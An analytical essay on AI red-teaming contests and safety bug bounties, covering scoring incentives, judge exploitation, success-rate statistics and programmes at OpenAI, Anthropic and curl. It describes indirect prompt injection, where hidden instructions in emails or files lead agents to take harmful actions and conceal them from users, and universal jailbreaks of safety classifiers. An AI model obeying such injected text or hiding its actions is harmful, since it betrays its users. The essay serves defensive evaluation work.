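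A session this short favours faults that people can find quickly. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76 percent of submissions showing faulty maths, 61 percent of those showing geographic misinformation and 45 percent of those showing legal misinformation. The chatbots were much harder to trick into breaking their own rules.

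*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented recent contest. Entrants tried to hijack agents through instructions hidden in material the agent would read, such as an email or a file. For an attempt to pass, the agent had to take a harmful action and, in most cases, give the user no hint of it in its reply. Entrants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, yet only about one submission in eight passed.

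| | DEF CON 2023 | Gray Swan 2025 | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 17,469 conversations | 1.8 million chats | 271,588 chats |
| Submitted for judging | 2,702 | Judged instantly | 67,634 |
| Accepted | 45 to 76% in three categories | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | A graphics card | $171,800 | $40,000 |

(The DEF CON totals for entrants and conversations come from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.)

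In the contest Dziemian and colleagues ran, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88 percent of attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for everyone else. The pattern seems to persist. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 red teamers for what appears to be its November 2026 contest, and only 1,179 of them succeeded at least once.

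This concentration narrows the range of attacks. Fifty people have favourite methods, and a model that resists those may still be vulnerable to one that none of them thought of.

### What repetition earns

Suppose a contest awards 10 points for every success, and finding a new failure takes 30 minutes while repeating a known one takes two. An entrant would earn 20 points an hour by finding new failures and 300 by repeating a known one. An entrant who wants to win should therefore find one failure and repeat it until the contest closes.

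| Scoring rule | New failures, points an hour | Repeats, points an hour | What it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for every success | 20 | 300 | Repeating one find |
| Repeats earn 1 point | 20 | 30 | Repeating one find, a little less profitably |
| Repeats earn nothing | 20 | 0 | Rewording an old find so that it looks new |
| New failures earn a 200-point bonus | 420 | 300 | Splitting one find into several "new" ones |
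| Severe failures earn 50 points instead of 10 | 100 | 1,500 | Repeating a severe find, or exaggerating a minor one |

Discounting repeats makes new failures the better choice only if each repeat earns less than two thirds of a point, a cut of more than 93 percent. With a bonus alone, a new failure would have to be worth more than 150 points in total.

Severity weights alone don't solve the problem because they raise the value of new and repeated failures equally. The table's assumption that severe failures take no longer to find is also generous. The weights become useful once repeats earn nothing. An entrant who can find a minor failure every 30 minutes then has an incentive to look for a severe one if finding it is likely to take less than two and a half hours.

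Any rule about duplicates also needs to define a duplicate. Dziemian and colleagues removed entries with exactly the same text for the same model and scenario, a check that an entrant can get around by changing one character. When they later looked for near-copies among the successes in their test set, the largest group had 63 entries, all from one person, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Three of the four other groups also came from one person each.

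The 2025 contest prevented people from scoring twice on the same model and target, but they could still adapt one idea to all 968 combinations. If an idea took 30 minutes to find and two minutes to adapt, and it worked on every combination, covering them all would take about 33 hours, compared with 484 hours to find a separate idea for each.

Those adapted attacks have some value, because an attack that works on nine models suggests a shared weakness that their developers would want to know about. But organisers can test whether attacks transfer automatically, without paying people to do it by hand. Dziemian and colleagues automatically reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, leaving out attacks that some models couldn't process. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3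 VL, one of the easier models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A success against a strong model is therefore much more informative, and a contest that gives the same points for beating a weak one encourages people to collect less useful attacks.

Microsoft tried blocking repeats in LLMail-Inject, a contest in which teams attacked a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 submissions over two phases, of which only 208,095 were unique. Some repetition was reasonable, since teams had to submit separately for each combination of model and defence. In the second phase, the organisers blocked known attacks and paraphrases of them. The share of submissions that succeeded fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, but the organisers had also strengthened the defences, so the block may explain only part of the fall. Blocking paraphrases could also reject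 a new idea that resembles an old one.

Other organisers have moved away from scoring entrants by count. In DEF CON's 2024 contest, entrants had to find flaws that the model's published documentation had missed, and the best single submission won the grand prize, according to the winner's account in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. A small event the following year, described in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed the judges. Entrants gain nothing from repetition under such rules, but judges have to read every submission, and entrants have a reason to favour entertaining attacks over dull faults that might matter more.

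### Entries that exploit the judge

An entrant who only wants the prize doesn't care whether an entry wins because the model misbehaved or because the judge made a mistake. When verdicts are instant, entrants can adjust an entry until the judge accepts it, much as training pushes a language model towards outputs that its reward model scores too highly.

Dziemian and colleagues limited this in two ways. In 39 of their 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. In most scenarios an AI judge also scored the agent's reply, but the organisers removed the entrant's text from the judge's input so that entrants couldn't address it directly. The organisers set the judge's pass mark from experience in earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data.

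Small judging errors matter most for the safest models. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and around 60 (0.5 percent) succeeded. If entrants submitted a quarter of those attempts, as they did across the whole contest, and the judges wrongly accepted one percent of the failures, about 30 of the 60 successes would be false. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest target, the same error rate would make only about 2 percent of successes false.

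The reruns suggest that the real error rate was lower than this. At least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. Random judging mistakes are unlikely to recur that often, though systematic ones could if the reruns used the same judges.

Appeals correct wrong rejections, because an entrant whose valid success was rejected will ask for a review, but they don't correct wrong acceptances. Nobody asks for a review of an undeserved acceptance, and rivals can't object to an entry they aren't allowed to see. The stricter judge that the 2025 organisers used for their test set helps with wrong acceptances, but it protects only the data. Some contests don't allow appeals. Under the rules of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, the organiser's decisions are final.

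### Holding back and sharing

The organisers of the 2025 contest set aside part of the prize money to share among all successes. In their example, 3,000 successes in the first two weeks would each earn $5 from a $15,000 pool. At 15,000 successes, each would earn $1, and later ones would earn nothing from the pool. Entrants therefore had good reason to submit early and keep their methods to themselves.

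A group of friends could still do well by breaking the secrecy rule. Each person's successes counted separately, so five people who shared one attack could each claim credit for it, and the organisers would receive five copies of the same information. LLMail-Inject removed this advantage by giving points to teams. But it also gave more points for levels that few teams had solved, so a team had even less reason to tell outsiders anything. Winning didn't require sharing either. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) names a team of one as the grand prize winner, with 36 of the 40 levels solved.

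Speed bonuses discourage people from holding back an attack during a contest, but not from saving it for the next one. Suppose an attack would earn $300 today and $1,000 in a richer contest in six months. Waiting has the higher expected payout if there is more than a 30 percent chance that the attack will still work and that nobody else will have submitted it first. Prizes vary enough to make this realistic. Dziemian and colleagues' contest offered $40,000 in prizes, whereas Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that one on the same type of attack in autumn 2026 offered $300,000. The developer can't fix the fault while the attack is withheld, and withheld attacks leave no record, so nobody knows how common this is.

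### Why a success rate is not a risk estimate

Contest organisers usually publish the percentage of attacks that succeeded. This figure depends heavily on the counting method, though readers may take it for the chance that a model will fail in ordinary use. Gray Swan's summary of the 2025 contest divides successes by chats, which gives about 3.5 percent overall. The paper on the same contest divides by user sessions and reports 12.7 percent.

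The success rate also depends on whether the contest penalizes failed attempts. LLMail-Inject did not, and teams that beat its toughest single detector made about 500 submissions, on average, before their first success. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest that favored attackers who needed the fewest attempts. That rule would raise the success rate, even for the same people attacking the same model, because it discourages wild guesses.

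Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that beat each defence. About one team in six managed to steal a figure from another email when all the defences were protecting GPT-4o-mini at once. This share is a more useful warning than a success rate below one percent, because a determined attacker can also keep trying.

Contest results can overstate or understate the risk agents face in real use. Dziemian and colleagues let entrants see the whole conversation, told them exactly which action to trigger, and asked companies to switch off their extra safety filters. They describe their figures as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the average includes thousands of clumsy attempts, so it can understate the risk from a criminal who reuses the best one.

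To estimate real risk, a developer would also need to know how often attacks occur. Suppose an email agent reads a million messages a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, which makes 100 attacks a day. If 0.5 percent succeed, one gets through every two days on average. If the attackers all copy a method that works half the time, about 50 get through every day. No contest can measure how often real attacks occur or predict which ones criminals will use.

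Comparisons between models are more reliable. Most models in the contest faced a similar number of entrants, between 130 and 160, and their ranking stayed largely the same throughout. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the results, suggests using such comparisons to help people choose models.

### Whether adversarial examples improve a model

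Researchers asked people to fool models well before these contests. For Adversarial NLI (2020), Nie and colleagues collected three rounds of examples in which people tried to fool a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and used each round to train the model for the next. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports that additional rounds improved performance on adversarial examples. Mixing the new examples with the original training data also improved scores on the original tests.

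Kaushik and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment using the interface of Dynabench, a platform for collecting this kind of data. They had 741 people write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and some people earned another 15 cents for each question that a particular model got wrong, which could double their pay. Because badly written questions can also fool a model, other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. If at least 20 percent of a person's checked questions failed this check, the researchers discarded all of that person's work.

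They trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each source. These are the results for one of them, RoBERTa, as the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on new ordinary questions | Tested on the original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT, another model | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
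| A random sample from people trying to fool BERT | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Training only on successful attacks raised the score on the adversarial test by six points but lowered it on the original dataset by almost ten. Training on the random sample, which included failed attempts, kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. Adding the original training data brought performance on the original dataset back to normal, but a model trained on the original data and the successful attacks scored only 58.3 percent on new ordinary questions. A model trained with ordinary questions in place of the attacks scored 75.0 percent. Across 12 other datasets, adversarial training usually made models worse than ordinary training did.

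These were small models answering factual questions, and teaching a modern agent to ignore hidden instructions is a different task. Still, the results are a good reason for contest organisers to keep failed attempts and for developers to mix contest entries with plenty of ordinary data.

The recent contests offer much better evidence about testing than about training. In the test set that Dziemian and colleagues built, 16 percent of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro had not been in the contest, so nobody had designed these attacks against it, and nothing in the results links its improvement to contest data. Showing such a link would require training two copies of a model, one on contest entries and the other on the same number of ordinary safety examples, and then having new people attack both.

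### Contest entrants and hourly staff

Contests look extremely cheap when measured by prize money per success, but this measure counts many repeated successes and leaves out the cost of running the models, building the scenarios and judging the entries. The 2025 prizes come to about $2.80 per success, and the prizes in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues come to $4.60. A red teamer paid $50 an hour who found one fault every 30 minutes would cost $25 per fault.

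They also leave out unpaid work. If each of the 1.8 million attempts in 2025 took one minute, entrants spent 30,000 hours on the contest and earned an average of $5.73 an hour. More than nine in ten won nothing. None of the three contests gave hourly-paid red teamers the same targets as entrants, so the results can't show which group finds more new faults per hour.

An open contest can attract people a recruiter would never have considered. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the top performer on the original Gray Swan Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Such contestants may become rarer. Fredrikson said that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has had to work to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking.

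Paid staff can also work on targets that entrants find boring, or that a company can't safely show to the public. Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with models that have no safeguards, and admits only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

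## Bug bounties for AI safety failures

Unlike a contest, which ends on a set date, a bug bounty can stay open for years and pay for each valid fault as it is reported. Its weakness is that a report takes very little effort to send but can take hours to check, and AI tools have made reports much easier to write. Most of the evidence comes from software projects because they have struggled with this problem for longer than AI developers have.

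### From report to fix

A bounty starts with a published list of the faults that qualify, called its scope. For example, the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers agents that leak a user's data, but not a chatbot that someone has tricked into being rude. A researcher who finds a qualifying fault sends a private report explaining how to trigger it and what harm it could do.

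Staff then triage the reports, sorting them into valid, duplicate and invalid ones and rating their severity. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) describes this work at curl, the free data-transfer tool he created, which has billions of installations. One of seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour. The maintainers then took from hours to several days to assess the report, testing the reporter's code and asking follow-up questions. They dismissed most reports.

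Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a fault, so staff also have to look for duplicates. Stenberg (2026) points out in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that duplicates become more common when several people run the same AI tool on the same code.

Severity normally determines the payment. When curl still had a bounty, it paid roughly $500 for a low-severity fault, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. According to Stenberg, reporters typically rated their finds several levels more severe than the maintainers did, and the two sides could argue at length. Finally, the maintainers fix the fault and publish a description so users know to update.

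### How AI failures differ

A software fault usually recurs when someone repeats the same steps, but a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. OpenAI therefore requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least 50 percent of the time. Suppose staff try each reported attack ten times and accept it if it works at least five times. They would have a 38 percent chance of rejecting an attack that works half the time. The rule saves triage time but excludes some dangerous attacks. Staff would almost always reject one that works a tenth of the time, yet a criminal who tried it on 20 people's agents would have an 88 percent chance of hijacking at least one.

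Severity is also harder to agree on. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

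One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak rates zero. A researcher and a company can agree on what the model did and still disagree about how severe the jailbreak is, because they disagree about what attackers could do without it.

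The scale would need changes before a company could use it to set bounty payments. A technique gets full marks for discoverability if it is public and none if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If payment followed the total, a researcher could earn more by publishing the technique first. A company could prevent this by fixing the score on the day the report arrives.

Fixing an AI failure may also take more than correcting the reported case. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model trained to refuse one jailbreak may still comply when it is reworded. Broader blocking also stops some harmless requests, as Anthropic knew when it gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than those on earlier models. Many AI bounties therefore pay for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many dangerous questions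 and reveal the broadest weaknesses.

### What AI companies pay for

These were the main programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026:

| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in its software | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other AI misuse that could cause real harm | $7,500 | Open to the public |
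| OpenAI Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks | None announced | Security researchers, through the bounty platform HackerOne |

The newest reward is for security faults. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for faults of medium, high and critical severity. It also introduced a bonus for well-documented reports and a loyalty programme with five tiers, which work like levels in a game.

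Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the safety figure. The best security find can earn about 23 times as much as the best report to the Safety Bug Bounty, so someone able to look for either has an obvious reason to choose security.

OpenAI has changed the terms of its biology bounty each round. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test to five questions and replaced the second prize with smaller, discretionary awards. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

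Anthropic has also relied on invitations. An early programme let selected researchers test safeguards before release and offered up to $15,000 per universal jailbreak, which a later programme raised to $25,000. In May 2026 the company opened a public bounty after a private phase, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*. Google has a separate reward programme for flaws in its AI products.

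### Who an all-or-nothing prize attracts

A 1 percent chance of winning a $20,000 prize is worth $200 on average, or $10 an hour for 20 hours of work. A specialist with a 10 percent chance would expect $2,000, or $100 an hour, and so would a beginner who wrongly believes their chance is 10 percent. The prize therefore attracts specialists and people who overestimate their chances, while a competent person who knows the odds and needs reliable income will probably look for other work.

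Partial payment can raise the expected reward considerably. If the person with a 1 percent chance of the main prize also had a 5 percent chance of a $10,000 second prize, their expected reward would rise from $10 to $35 an hour. A discretionary award adds less, because nobody can count on a sum the company hasn't specified.

curl paid for each valid fault, but most of the money still went to a few people. In the program's first five and a half years, curl made 69 bounty payments to 27 people, averaging $1,220 each. The top five earned 69 percent of the total. The top earner, Harry Sintonen, received $29,620 for 25 reports. That was a good return for curl, but it gave him only about $5,400 a year, which is hardly enough to live on.

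### What checking costs

If 5 percent of reports are valid and each takes an hour to check, reviewers spend 20 hours on triage for every valid report. The actual figure at curl could be much higher. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If 5 percent are valid, that is 30 to 240 person-hours per valid report.

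Of the first 477 reports to curl's bounty, about 15 percent were vulnerabilities, 19 percent were ordinary bugs and 65 percent were neither. Stenberg still called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success", because the worst reports took only minutes to reject. He warned that long, good-looking reports were the bigger danger, and AI tools soon made those easy to produce. Some AI-generated reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened.

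By early July 2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports had been valid, and about 20 percent were obvious "AI slop". The slop can't account for the whole decline, because removing it would have raised the valid rate to only about 6 percent. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many people who sent the other reports, and that researchers had already found the easiest faults.

Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg hoped to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies" and expected the best researchers to keep reporting without pay.

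### What happened after curl stopped paying

The curl project left HackerOne when it ended the bounty and returned in March, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the false reports had almost disappeared by April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent were valid. Together, these figures imply about six times as many valid findings per week as in 2025. Almost every report showed signs of AI use. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, up from perhaps twelve the year before.

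Some evidence suggests that the end of the rewards deserves credit. Google was still paying $100 to $31,337 for flaws in its open-source software when it stopped accepting product reports in October 2026. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of a rising number of automated reports were invalid. The pause lasts until 2027.

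But AI tools were also improving quickly, and curl had changed platforms twice. Money can't be the only cause of bad reports either, since Ruby, Node and Rails were also paying and HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise there in 2025. Curl does show that a project can attract many valid reports without paying for them, but it may be unusual because it is famous and AI companies like to try their tools on it.

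The improvement created a different problem, because good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes a stretch of October 2026 when curl received about ten reports a day. The maintainers were close to exhaustion, and from 26 October they asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the faults, but he saw no way to avoid it.

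Many of the new finds are real but trivial. In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined voluntarily sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining one had the problem backwards, so the suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Overall, 91 percent of the claims identified a real problem, but only 11 percent identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap comes from curl's decision to be stricter about minor vulnerabilities.

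Other programmes have received the same mixture of valid and junk reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or poor. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), the chief executive says that HackerOne's payouts to researchers rose 26 percent in the first half of the year, that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222 percent, and that the number of programmes covering AI systems doubled in two years. If the last two figures cover the same period, the average programme received about 60 percent more valid reports. HackerOne sells these programmes, but its rising payouts would be hard to explain if AI-generated reports were all junk.

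AI safety bounties are likely to face a version of curl's problem, because a chatbot can produce many variations on a jailbreak and the developer has to decide which ones matter.

### Keeping weak reports out

Reputation scores are the most game-like remedy. HackerOne lowers a researcher's score when a company rejects a report as invalid. This matters to people who have spent years building a reputation, but Stenberg found that newcomers could open another account. A score is better used to decide who gets faster attention or access to private programmes, because newcomers who start again then lose their progress towards those benefits.

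A refundable deposit would deter newcomers too. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and the company keeps the deposit if the report is invalid. Someone with a 5 percent chance of being right would gain $25 on average from the reward, so with a deposit of just over $26 they would expect to lose money. A careful researcher with a 50 percent chance would gain $250 on average from the reward and lose $13 from the same deposit. But for a $5,000 reward, the deposit would have to be about $263, more than many honest researchers could risk. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and shut out some people who had found real bugs.

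Companies can also limit how many reports each person submits. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) says that Apple capped the number of open reports in August 2026, and raises concerns about delays to credible reports. A cap makes people choose their best finds, but it restricts a prolific expert as much as a spammer unless the company raises the limit for people with a good record.

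Making a bounty invitation-only is the most direct way to reduce triage, and it is sensible for dangerous subjects such as biology, but the company may turn away talented people with unusual backgrounds. OpenAI's bio bounty asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and the Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's early contests might not have looked promising on such a form.

Legal protection may bring in careful researchers who would otherwise stay away, though it doesn't stop bad reports. Under a safe harbour, a company promises not to sue or ban people who follow its testing rules. Researchers need this more for AI safety than for many other kinds of testing, because looking for jailbreaks means asking a model for things the company's terms forbid. However, a company can waive only its own rights. OpenAI, for example, tells researchers who test its agents' connections to outside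 tools that they must also obey the terms of the companies that run those tools. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent researchers from warning other developers whose models share a weakness.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

Anthropic's tests of its safety classifiers in 2024 and 2025 show how quickly someone can win a prize that nobody had won before. These classifiers block harmful questions and answers, especially about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a private test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to find a universal jailbreak, for up to $15,000, but none succeeded, according to MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*.

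HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the next test, in which Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels. In one week of February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Anthropic had changed the classifiers between the tests because the first version refused too many harmless requests. The difference in results may reflect that change as well as the new participants.

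Even if the model hasn't changed, a small group's failure to break it is weak evidence that it will withstand attack. If 50 approved researchers each have an independent 1 percent chance of breaking it, there is a 61 percent chance that all of them will fail. If 1,000 equally able attackers then try the released model, at least one is almost certain to succeed.

A larger unclaimed prize is better evidence that a model is hard to break, provided that skilled people were allowed to enter and tried. A larger prize gives them reason to keep trying at lower odds of success. A specialist who values their time at $100 an hour should stop once another hour adds less than a 0.2 percent chance of winning $50,000. With a $25,000 prize, they should stop at 0.4 percent.

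A prize can also go unclaimed when the model is unsafe. The GPT-5.5 round required one prompt to get answers to all five questions without triggering moderation, but a real attacker could use a different prompt for each question or might need only one answer. Someone who has a working jailbreak might also prefer to keep it rather than submit it.

A company could make an unclaimed prize much more informative by publishing how many people tried, for how long, and how close they came. In its July announcement, OpenAI gave none of these details for its earlier biology rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether it doubled the prize because the safeguards had held or because too few people had tried to break them.
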